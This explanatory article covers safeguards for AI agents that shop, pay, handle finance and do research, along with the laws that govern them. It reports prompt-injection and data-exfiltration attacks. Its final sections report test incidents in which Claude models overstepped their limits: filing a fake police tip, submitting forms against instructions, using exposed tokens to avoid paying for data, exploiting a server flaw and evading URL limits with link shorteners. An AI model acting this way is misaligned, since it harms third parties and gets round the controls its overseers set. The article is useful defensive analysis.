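Approval at checkout doesn't work well for someone who wants an agent to buy things while they sleep. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the user approve the conditions of a purchase in advance. More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

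AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the purchase. The merchant sells it, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. A credential provider supplies the means of payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user gives consent. The specification doesn't allow a language model to run the trusted surface, and it requires every check to run in ordinary, predictable code.

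Suppose a user wants a particular pair of running shoes by Friday, for at most $120, from either of two shops.

1. The agent writes two open mandates, which are documents that state the user's conditions. The checkout mandate describes the shoes. The payment mandate contains the $120 budget, the two shops and the card. Both include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and an expiry time.
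2. The trusted surface shows the conditions to the user, who signs them.
3. On Wednesday night one of the shops offers the shoes for $104. It sends the agent a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent prepares closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash, a code computed from the checkout that would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the item.
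5. The credential provider, and the card network where it takes part, compare the purchase with the conditions in the payment mandate. If it complies, the provider releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant checks that the hash matches the checkout it sent and that the shoes meet the user's conditions. The payment processor checks that the credential covers this checkout, and both return signed receipts.

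If the user is present, they sign the finished checkout instead, and the agent needs no conditions. The table shows where each version sets the terms.

| Term | User present | User absent | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Exact total in the checkout | Budget or range in the open payment mandate | Credential provider, sometimes the card network |
| Merchant | Shop that signed the checkout | Permitted payees in the open payment mandate | Credential provider, sometimes the card network |
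| Items | Exact basket | Conditions in the open checkout mandate | Merchant |
| Expiry | User signs at the time of purchase | Expiry time in both open mandates | Each party that verifies a mandate |

The payments company Eco's list of available payment conditions also includes a date range and rules on repeat purchases. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

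This arrangement protects well against an agent that exceeds its authority. Text hidden in a web page might cause the agent to try to buy a $900 watch, but the credential provider would refuse, because the agent cannot change the conditions the user signed. The arrangement protects less well against a bad choice within those conditions. If the user had signed only for "running shoes under $120", a manipulated agent could buy an unsuitable pair for $119 and pass every check.

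AP2's specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, yet it makes the agent responsible for not using the same open mandate for several purchases. A credential provider that kept its own record of spending against the mandate would enforce this rule more reliably. The proof of consent can also vary in strength, because AP2 accepts either the user's own credential or a list of trusted agent providers. In the second case, the proof is only as reliable as the provider.

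### Agent tokens and what was in use in late 2026

The card networks limit agents through tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says Visa's tokens are card credentials tied to a specific agent. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after a dispute.

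Mastercard has focused more on businesses. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy advertising and web services for a launch. ChatGPT Wallet was the first integration of American Express's agent programme, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

A token shows that an agent may charge a card, while a checkout mandate shows what the user agreed to buy. If a pair of shoes arrives in the wrong colour, only the mandate helps to settle whose mistake it was. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each purchase the user approves, which serves some of the same purpose as a mandate.

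In November 2026 much of this was still new or planned. All three networks supported ChatGPT Wallet, but only for a small group of subscribers who approved every purchase. OpenAI expects that users will later be able to approve purchases in advance by amount, category or period. Google began offering checkout in its Gemini app and AI search in Canada on 4 November, according to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA*. It uses Google Pay and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for connecting agents with shops. UCP's documentation treats AP2 mandates as an extension, so the Canadian launch doesn't show that shoppers were signing them.

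Walmart's approach was closer to advance approval. In October it announced that customers could give each agent its own profile and allow the agent to spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. By default the customer still approves each purchase, and Walmart may ask for further approval even within the limit. By mid-November Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) described the caps as available.

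TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* reports on a British trial by Lloyds Bank and the payments company TrueLayer, in which an agent paid for pizzas directly from a customer's bank account, without a card. The agent could request payments only within per-transaction and monthly limits, and it never had the customer's banking password. The customer confirmed the order before the agent paid, so the trial tested the payment method more than the agent's judgment.

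### Deposits, bookings and a catering order

A limit on payment may not be enough if an agent can also make commitments. Meta's guide to the Rule of Two includes a hypothetical travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. Meta requires a person to confirm any action the assistant takes, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. Covering more than payments is sensible because a hotel may charge a guest who never arrives, even if the booking was free. Meta also restricts the assistant to web addresses that trusted sources have returned, which makes it harder to leak the user's details through an address, as EchoLeak did with Copilot.

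In March 2026 Semafor reported that an agent in a Manchester student project had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval. Seven agents were organising a technology networking event under the oversight of three people. One agent, Gaskell, emailed a Semafor reporter to promote the event. When the reporter asked for its raw logs, Gaskell revealed that another agent had placed the order and had then lost its access to email. Semafor did not make clear how the agent ordered the food or whether anyone paid for it.

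Those details determine whether a spending cap would have helped. If the agent paid by card, a cap of £200 per purchase would have stopped the order, but a cap of £2,000 would have let it through. If it ordered by email and the caterer meant to send an invoice later, a payment cap would not have stopped the order. The caterer could have bought the ingredients and expected to be paid before the agent had spent anything. The loss of email access suggests, but doesn't prove, that the order went by email. If it did, the team needed an approval step for outgoing messages, so that a person reviewed the order before it was sent.

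Even if a cap had applied, the agent could have bought food the event did not need, as long as the order stayed under the cap. Without a monthly limit as well, it could also have got round the cap by placing several smaller orders.

### Who wants a person at the checkout

Payment firms and AI companies mostly regard human approval of each purchase as temporary. Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first but is building for a time when they won't. Francesco Simoneschi, TrueLayer's chief executive, thinks agents will buy gifts for people as early as next year.

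The argument for letting an agent buy without approval is strongest for small, repeated purchases. Suppose checking an order takes 15 seconds and the buyer values their time at $20 an hour, so each check costs about 8 cents. If the buyer catches 90% of mistakes and each mistake would cost $3 to fix, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 1 order in 32 is wrong. If each mistake would cost $100, checking is worthwhile if more than about 1 order in 1,080 is wrong. A buyer might therefore let an agent reorder paper towels but insist on approving a flight. A buyer who requires approval can also miss a purchase, for example if a returned concert ticket goes on sale at three in the morning.

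In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, cited by Digiday, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed, including 41% who would not do it at all. Another 31% said they were likely to. Among early adopters, however, 62% would allow it. The question was hypothetical, and people may change their minds after a few successful orders.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how much access to give AI agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, and Engadget reports that Delta and United Airlines ban agents from making purchases. Shopify lets agents prepare a purchase but leaves the buyer in control of the checkout, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

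These policies reflect commercial interests as well as safety concerns. Amazon cited privacy and security when it blocked Muse, but it also wants shoppers to use its own agent, Alexa. It also earns a great deal from advertising, which shoppers may never see if an agent goes straight to the checkout. Card networks and payment companies, by contrast, benefit when more transactions are completed.

A retailer can also benefit from agents without letting them pay. Adobe found that in September 2026, visitors who reached American shopping sites from AI tools were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors. Purchases that an agent completes from start to finish are still a small business by comparison. The research company eMarketer forecasts that they will total $1.44 billion in the United States this year and grow by about 11% in each of the next two years. For now, most of the commercial value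 seems to come from helping shoppers choose, which agents can do even when a person completes the checkout.

### Failed purchases, mistaken orders and who bears the loss

There seem to be no public figures on how many purchases shoppers abandon when an agent asks for approval. The Indian Express reports that DoorDash and Uber have received relatively few orders from agents, but low interest or blocked access could explain that as easily as inconvenient approvals could.

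There is better evidence that shops' own defences obstruct agents' purchases. Retailers have spent years tuning their systems to stop automated purchases, and OpenAI warns that these systems may block, decline or cancel legitimate orders from its wallet. Help Net Security explains that the tokens work with existing checkouts, but shops' fraud software may still refuse the sale. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise signed requests from agents and is working with fraud-prevention companies on the problem. Until they solve it, a shop may still reject an order after the buyer has approved it and passed the fingerprint check.

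There is also little data on mistaken orders. OpenAI's 13 errors in 100 tasks came from an early model without safeguards, and only some of them involved purchases. Current agents probably make fewer mistakes, but shoppers have no published error rate for purchases to base a spending limit on.

When an order goes wrong, the loss may fall on the buyer, the shop, the bank or the company behind the agent. Global News reports that Visa intends to apply its usual rules, asking whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Visa's Jack Forestell acknowledged a harder case, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." He said that Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent such cases. Those changes may make them rarer, but they don't settle who pays when one occurs. Quartz reports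 that banks are especially worried about who would be responsible for fraud if an agent used a customer's account.

The AI companies have been careful to limit their own liability. Anthropic makes users responsible for what Claude does in their browser, including purchases. OpenAI says its wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as claims over defective items, and that merchants handle returns. Neither company promises in these terms to compensate a buyer whose agent made a poor choice.

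Better records could even weaken the buyer's position. If an agent puts the wrong size in the basket and the user approves it with a fingerprint, the record shows that the user authorised that size. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can establish what each party saw, but the specification leaves others to resolve disputes. Disputes are harder to resolve when the user approves a purchase in advance. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A user who signed for running shoes under $120 agreed to a price, but may never have agreed to an unsuitable $119 pair. If the shop delivered what the agent ordered, the buyer's best remedy is probably the shop's returns policy.

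## Agents in banks and finance departments

Long before AI agents, finance departments required two people to make each payment, to guard against fraud and mistakes. A clerk enters the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and a second person compares the entry with the purchase order and releases the money. Banks call this dual control, or maker-checker. The payment system enforces it by blocking the login that created a payment from releasing it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a typing mistake goes through only if the second person also misses it.

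A company can fit an agent into this arrangement by giving it only the clerk's role. The agent enters payments through an account that cannot release them. If a forged invoice contains an instruction to pay at once, the agent can only add a payment to the queue. An approval step normally adds work, but the company was already paying someone to check and release payments, so this limit adds little cost.

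The separation between preparing and releasing payments can fail if the agent uses an employee's login. Suppose a finance manager who releases payments also runs an agent that prepares them, and the agent logs in as one of the clerks. The payment system records a clerk and a manager, although the manager controls both accounts. OpenAI advises companies to give agents separate identities from their staff and to keep records that link each action to the person who started the task. With that information, a payment system could stop that person from releasing payments the agent prepared.

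The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, extends this division to other jobs in a bank. In its examples, a customer service agent can read account information but not transfer money, a risk agent can analyse a customer's finances but not carry out a decision, and a compliance agent can examine transactions but not approve them. A trading agent, however, may work with the systems that manage the firm's positions, within set limits. FINOS also recommends tightening an agent's access based on factors such as the value of a transaction, the sensitivity of the customer or the time of day.

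FINOS wants a separate component, the tool manager, to check the agent's identity and role before passing on any request. But an agent that can run commands on a computer can bypass this check, so FINOS also wants the operating system to restrict which programs the agent can start. It advises keeping refusal messages short, because an agent that keeps retrying could use detailed ones to learn what the limits are.

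FINOS recommends that several agents of different types take part in approving high-risk operations, with a person added above a set level of risk. Using several agents is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because two agents that run on the same language model may both accept a forged invoice for the same reason, while two clerks may notice different things. A second agent adds more protection if it gets its information elsewhere, for example by comparing the bank details with the supplier's record without reading the invoice.

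### A renewal that passes every payment limit

A company that lets its agent release payments may rely on a limit per payment instead. Such a limit wouldn't stop the invoice agent in OpenAI's example from renewing the lapsing document-signing subscription. Suppose the renewal costs $1,200, the supplier is on file and the agent may pay up to $2,000. The payment system checks the supplier and the amount, then sends the money. It can't distinguish this renewal from a $1,200 payment the agent made to the same supplier a month earlier, for an invoice that a manager had approved.

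Lowering the limit wouldn't help. A $1,000 limit would block the renewal but also the approved invoice, and it would still allow a $900 renewal. The company already owed the money for the invoice but not for the renewal, and a limit on payment size doesn't account for that difference.

OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent's authority to its task. In a finance department, this could work as follows:

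1. A manager approves invoice 4471, and the company's software opens a task for paying it.
2. The software issues a task token, a credential that records the purpose of the task, who started it and which agent is carrying it out.
3. The agent exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that permits one payment, for the approved amount, to the bank account in the supplier's record.
4. The payment system compares the proposed payment with the approved invoice before it sends the money.

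When the agent finds that the subscription is about to lapse, it can't get a credential to pay for the renewal because there is no approved invoice. It has to ask for new authority, and a person decides whether to renew for another year. Routine invoices still get paid in the meantime.

This protection depends on who can create the approval. If the agent can raise purchase orders, and the software treats a purchase order as approval, the agent can raise one for the renewal and then pay against it. The protection also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Renewing the subscription is clearly outside "pay invoice 4471", but arguably part of "keep invoice processing running".

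Task-scoped limits also create work, because bills for things like electricity or legal advice often arrive without a purchase order. If 150 of a company's 1,000 monthly invoices go to a clerk for this reason, and each takes three minutes, the clerk spends seven and a half hours a month on them. FINOS warns that overly restrictive privileges can make agents less effective, that rules which depend on context may slow systems down, and that applying them consistently across many systems takes significant effort.

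### What DBS and other firms use agents for

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, uses AI models and agents in its legal and compliance work. According to Berita Harian's *MAS jalin kerjasama dengan penggiat industri kewangan rangka perlindungan ejen AI* (2026), they help draft reports on suspicious transactions, sort corporate clients by money-laundering risk and negotiate standard terms with suppliers. They also detect fraud in real time. In May 2026 the bank was still testing agents for more complex workflows in Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere.

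Some of these jobs come closer to a decision than others. Drafting a report on a suspicious transaction is preparation, since someone can still correct the draft before the bank files it. Assigning a client's risk category may come closer to a decision, because staff could rely on the category when they decide how closely to examine the client. Negotiating with a supplier carries the most obvious risk of an unwanted commitment, even if the agent has no access to money, because the supplier may take a message from the bank as agreement.

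It is less clear who makes the final decision in each case. DBS says in *Agentic AI is here* that its people oversee and evaluate every approach. That could mean that a committee approves each application in advance or that an employee checks each result, which are very different safeguards. DBS's chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, said that the bank's AI initiatives produced S$1 billion of value in 2025, but this figure covers all of its AI. It doesn't show how much time the agents save, or how much more they would save with wider authority.

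Other firms have tried using software to check an agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with industry called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Its case studies involve the bank OCBC, Ant, Visa and Mastercard, and cover corporate banking, wealth management and insurance. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that participants have tested the framework in areas including payments and treasury operations.

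The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* lists SAFR's four parts. Suppose a company's treasury agent proposes moving S$2 million into the account that pays salaries. The system first checks that it recognises the agent, then looks up the controls that apply to the transfer. A "disposition engine" decides how to handle the request, for example by allowing it, blocking it or sending it to a person. An audit log records the outcome and the reasons. This could remove the need for a second person to check routine transfers while keeping that check for unusual ones, but Xinhua's report gives no error rates or time savings from the tests.

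American brokers seem cautious too. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees them, found that they most often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert, January 2026) describes the kinds of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including agents that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, told The Business Times that many banks were still running pilots in controlled environments. He thought the harder step was using agents in regulated work, where their output affects a customer's risk rating or the advice a customer receives.

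### What regulators advise

Regulators' most specific statements about agents are mostly advice. Law firm Debevoise's analysis *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) identifies agents as a new focus of the report FINRA published in December 2025. In its chapter *GenAI*, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that their reasoning may be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it does not specify any action that a person must approve.

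SAFR has even less legal weight, although a regulator helped produce it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. A bank can therefore ignore SAFR's design without going against anything MAS has asked it to do.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they cover every financial institution and every kind of AI. Firms have until October 2027 to put governance and risk assessment in place, and until October 2028 to meet the remaining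 expectations, which include testing and human control.

Under the guidelines, each firm should keep an inventory of its AI systems that names the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Firms should consider a system's autonomy when assessing its risk. Basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, while lending and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether further guidance on agents is needed.

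The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that makes recommendations on financial regulation, advised firms in its final guidance of October 2026 to define when an agent must seek human approval, based on the risk of each use. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The FSB warned instead that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems sensible because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior clerk may expect it to have a clerk's judgment.

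### What the law requires

The binding rules are older and mostly don't mention agents. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business, whether a person or an agent does the work. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". A broker could therefore break a binding rule by supervising an agent badly, even though FINRA's advice on agents is optional.

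Britain and Australia place responsibility on individual executives. Britain's senior managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, holds firms and their senior managers responsible for AI systems whether the firm built or bought them. The authority has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's agent.

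Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has worked in a similar way for banks since March 2024 and for insurers since March 2025. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) runs it jointly with the securities regulator. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio said that APRA and the British regime both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. That is the effect, although both regimes assign responsibility for parts of a business and cover AI because those parts use it. Neither requires a person to approve each of an agent's actions. An executive could let an agent release payments, but would have to be able to defend that decision later.

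Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their point of view and contest the decision.

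A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by describing automated work as preparation for a human decision. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Article 22 could likewise apply to a bank whose agent recommends refusing loans if its staff accept nearly every recommendation. European data protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

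Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. In finance, the high-risk uses include assessing an individual's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not detecting fraud. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every decision, so a lender has to consider Article 22 of the GDPR separately.

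EU amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed Article 14 and the other high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 22 already applies. Neither article would normally stop an agent from paying a company's supplier, because the payment isn't a significant decision about an individual. The strictest laws on human involvement therefore cover lending and insurance, and businesses largely decide for themselves how to control agents that handle invoices.

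### The case for automating the decision

When a company requires a person to make the final decision, it loses money mainly through delay. Some suppliers offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days. If approval of a $10,000 invoice comes a day too late, the company loses $200, which is 400 times the cost of a 50-cent review. Delay matters even more in cash management. A company that keeps $20 million in an account that pays no interest, instead of one that pays 4% a year, loses about $2,200 a day. An agent could move the money at night or over a weekend, when nobody is there to approve the transfer.

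The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes a planned sandbox, or controlled trial, that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced on 19 November 2026. In the trial, agents could monitor a company's cash and upcoming payments, then decide when and where to move funds. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the banks would set their own controls and the terms on which they accept the agent's instructions. MAS is also helping to develop a protocol that would let a bank check an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow.

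When payments are small and numerous, staff costs strengthen the case for letting agents release them without human review. If each review costs 50 cents, reviewing 100,000 payments costs $50,000. Consistency is a better argument for conventional software than for agents. People get tired and may treat identical invoices differently, but a language model's answer can also change with the wording of an invoice. A company that values consistency could let the agent read the documents and use fixed rules, which give the same answer every time, to decide whether to release a payment.

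The need for accountability is only a limited objection to automating payment approvals. Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for the results, and that person exists whether or not a clerk releases each payment. A clerk who approves hundreds of payments without reading them adds little accountability. But a company that automates the decision loses a person who can explain why a particular payment went out. SAFR's audit log would help to reconstruct what happened by recording which checks the system applied, but it may not show why the agent proposed the payment.

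Repeated error is the more serious problem. Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month and its clerks get 1% of them wrong, for unrelated reasons. The company can plan for about 100 mistakes a month. Now suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month an update causes it to misread every invoice. The average number of mistakes is the same, but they all come at once. At $2,000 a payment, the company could send out $20 million wrongly before anyone notices.

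*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports a speech in which MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned that customers' agents could move money faster and for smaller gains. If many agents respond to the same small change in interest rates, a bank could quickly lose a large amount of deposits. Each company's agent might be acting correctly within its mandate, so limiting any one of them would not prevent this.

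Within a single company, errors that repeat are easier to find. If an agent prepares 1,000 payments in a day and a fault affects 5% of them, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the errors. At 30 seconds per payment, checking the sample takes 25 minutes, while checking every payment takes more than eight hours. The check prevents losses only if the company holds the whole batch until it is complete. Sampling is poor protection against a single forged invoice, which has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. A company could therefore let software release small payments to established suppliers after a sample check, and require a person to release any payment that is large, goes to a new supplier or uses changed bank details.

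## Research agents that read but may not act

Research seems like the easiest job to give an agent safely, because the user only wants a report. A payment agent needs some power over money, but an agent researching makers of industrial pumps may only need to read. A developer could give it tools to search the web and open pages, leave out every tool that changes anything, and expect it to be just as useful.

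Limiting an agent to reading the web is difficult because its browser has to send a request to someone else's computer to open a page. That request can carry information out or trigger an action.

### What a web request can do

The EchoLeak flaw in Copilot showed that a request to a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. Willison (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this in an ordinary Claude chat, which may have access to memories of the user's earlier conversations. The attacker publishes a page with instructions for the model to append the user's recent answers to an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. A tool that only fetches pages can therefore leak data just as an email tool can.

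Web forms add a different risk, because submitting one may book a room, file an application or open a complaint. Browsers normally use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit this kind of form. A developer could block POST requests, which would prevent many unwanted submissions. But some databases also use POST for searches, so the block would wrongly stop searches on sites that a researcher needs. It would also miss some actions, because opening a link that looks like an ordinary page can cancel a subscription or confirm an order.

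### Meta's browsing assistant

Meta's guide to the Rule of Two includes a hypothetical research assistant that carries both of these risks. It reads untrusted pages, fills out forms and sends requests to any address it chooses. To compensate, Meta restricts its access to private data. The assistant's browser runs in an isolated sandbox without preloaded session data, such as the cookies that keep a user logged in.

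An ordinary browser may be logged in to its owner's email, bank and company intranet, and an agent using that browser can open all of them, whatever its task is. Meta's sandbox doesn't have the user's cookies, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction to open the user's mailbox only reaches a login page.

If a user asks this assistant to compare three pump makers, one maker's website might tell it to send everything it knows to an outside address. The assistant may obey, but most of what it can send comes from public pages, except for the user's own request. If the user wrote "We plan to buy this company for $40 million, so find out about its debts", the attacker learns about the plan. Meta advises developers to tell users how the assistant might share their data, but this helps only if users then leave secrets out of their requests.

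The assistant also can't read subscription journals or anything else behind a login. A company could relax this limit by giving it a separate account for one journal. A hijacked assistant could then misuse that subscription, but it still couldn't reach the user's email.

### The one-way switch

Many research questions need both public and private information. A company reviewing a supplier may want to compare news reports with its own contracts, for example. Meta's one-way switch lets an agent use both in one session, one after the other. In the supplier review, it could work as follows:

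1. The agent searches the web for news and public filings about the supplier, with no access to the company's files.
2. The software around the model disables the web tools and every other way of communicating outside the company. The model has no means of turning them back on.
3. The software gives the agent access to the contracts.
4. The agent writes its report.

Any malicious text the agent read in the first step is still in its context when it opens the contracts. The text can't make the agent send the contracts to anyone, but it could distort the report, perhaps by making the agent recommend a competitor. Access to the internal files should be read-only, since a hijacked agent could otherwise alter the supplier's records. The program that displays the report also needs protection against leaks like EchoLeak.

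Once the agent has read the private files, it can no longer look up anything it learns from them. Suppose the contracts reveal that the supplier has moved production to a subsidiary the agent had never come across. The agent can't find out whether a regulator has fined that subsidiary, so it can only list the question in its report. After considering whether the search itself would reveal anything confidential, an employee could then start a new session with web access and enter only the subsidiary's name.

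This is a small inconvenience for one or two such questions, but a larger one when the agent has to return to the files after each answer. If an investigation needs six rounds and an employee takes 20 minutes to notice and pass on each question, the switch adds two hours to a job the agent might have finished in half an hour. Reversing the order would let the agent search for whatever it found in the contracts, but any page it then opened could contain instructions to send the contracts out.

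### What commercial research modes allow

The main AI companies let their research agents combine private files with the open web. Anthropic's Research mode, announced in April 2025, searches both the web and the user's connected work files. OpenAI added connected files to its deep research tool the same year, and in November 2025 Google let Gemini's Deep Research use a person's Gmail, Drive and Chat alongside web sources. These modes are built to search and write reports, and don't need tools for sending messages or making payments. Google also shows users a research plan they can edit before the work starts. This can stop the agent from researching the wrong thing, but users can't tell from the plan what the agent will read on the pages it finds.

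OpenAI's 2025 guide for developers who use its deep research models shows that an agent can leak private data even without write actions. The private data sources that developers connected could offer only two functions, search and fetch, and OpenAI did not support human approval for these because they only read. The guide described an attack on an agent that reads a company's customer records and searches the web for background on each customer. A malicious page could contain instructions to include a customer's record in the agent's next web request, which would leak the record through tools that only read. For sensitive data, OpenAI suggested doing the public research first, then making a second call to the model with access to the private data but not the web. This is similar to Meta's one-way switch, but the developer has to build it.

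Anthropic restricts which web addresses Claude can open. According to Willison, the fetch tool in ordinary Claude chats accepts only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. The attack he describes fails because neither the user nor the search tool would have supplied an address with the user's answers added to the end. Software outside the model enforces the rule. Unfortunately, the rule also prevents Claude from working out an address for itself. If it finds a company's 2025 annual report, for example, it can't change the year in the address to look for the 2024 one.

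Willison was impressed by this design but reported in July 2026 that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in it. Anthropic had warned in its developer documentation in 2025 that some risk of leaks remained, and recommended using the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a lockdown mode in ChatGPT to protect against attacks that hijack a model through a web page, according to TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

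### Forms that Claude submitted during tests

These protections are mainly meant to stop attackers, but an agent can also misuse a website when no attacker is involved. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which Claude models had used real websites in ways the company didn't intend. These cases happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so they don't show how often customers' agents do such things.

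In one test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Anthropic's description, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). One page was a public appeal for information about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

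The model needed little more than a live browser to submit the fake murder tip, because the form did not require a name or an account. Its instructions prohibited logging in, sharing personal information and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That may be right, but a detective who received the tip could not have known it. The website's filter marked the tip as spam, and Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that it never reached the unit that vets tips.

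A stricter instruction might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but the model submitted it several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. Following such an instruction requires a model to identify the last click, which websites don't always make clear. Software that intercepted the request could have held it back regardless of the model's prediction.

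In a third case, Anthropic gave an unreleased research model a practice copy of a government form. The copy either failed to load or was closed by the model by accident, and the model submitted the real form. The practice copy was meant to keep the test harmless, but it couldn't do so while the model could still reach the real website.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 applications for American visas through a public form, a State Department spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. All of them were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the other to May 2026, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all of them to 2026. Anthropic did not name the agency in the test with the practice form, so it is unclear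 whether the visa applications came from that test or from another task.

### Workarounds without an attacker

In other cases from Anthropic's report, an agent looking for information got around a limit on what it could read. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was looking for data from a local government's property map. The data was public, but the government charged for it. The map's settings file, which the site sends to every visitor's browser, contained working access tokens, and the model used them to query the server directly. While working for an Anthropic researcher, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying. Meta withholds credentials from its research assistant, but this doesn't help if a website exposes working credentials to its visitors.

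In another test, an error stopped Claude Mythos Preview from using a university's public analysis tool. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. Anthropic had also limited the length of the addresses that some of its fetch tools could open, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several models got around these limits by using link-shortening services. A short link can redirect to a long address, so a tool that checks only the short link may let the long address through.

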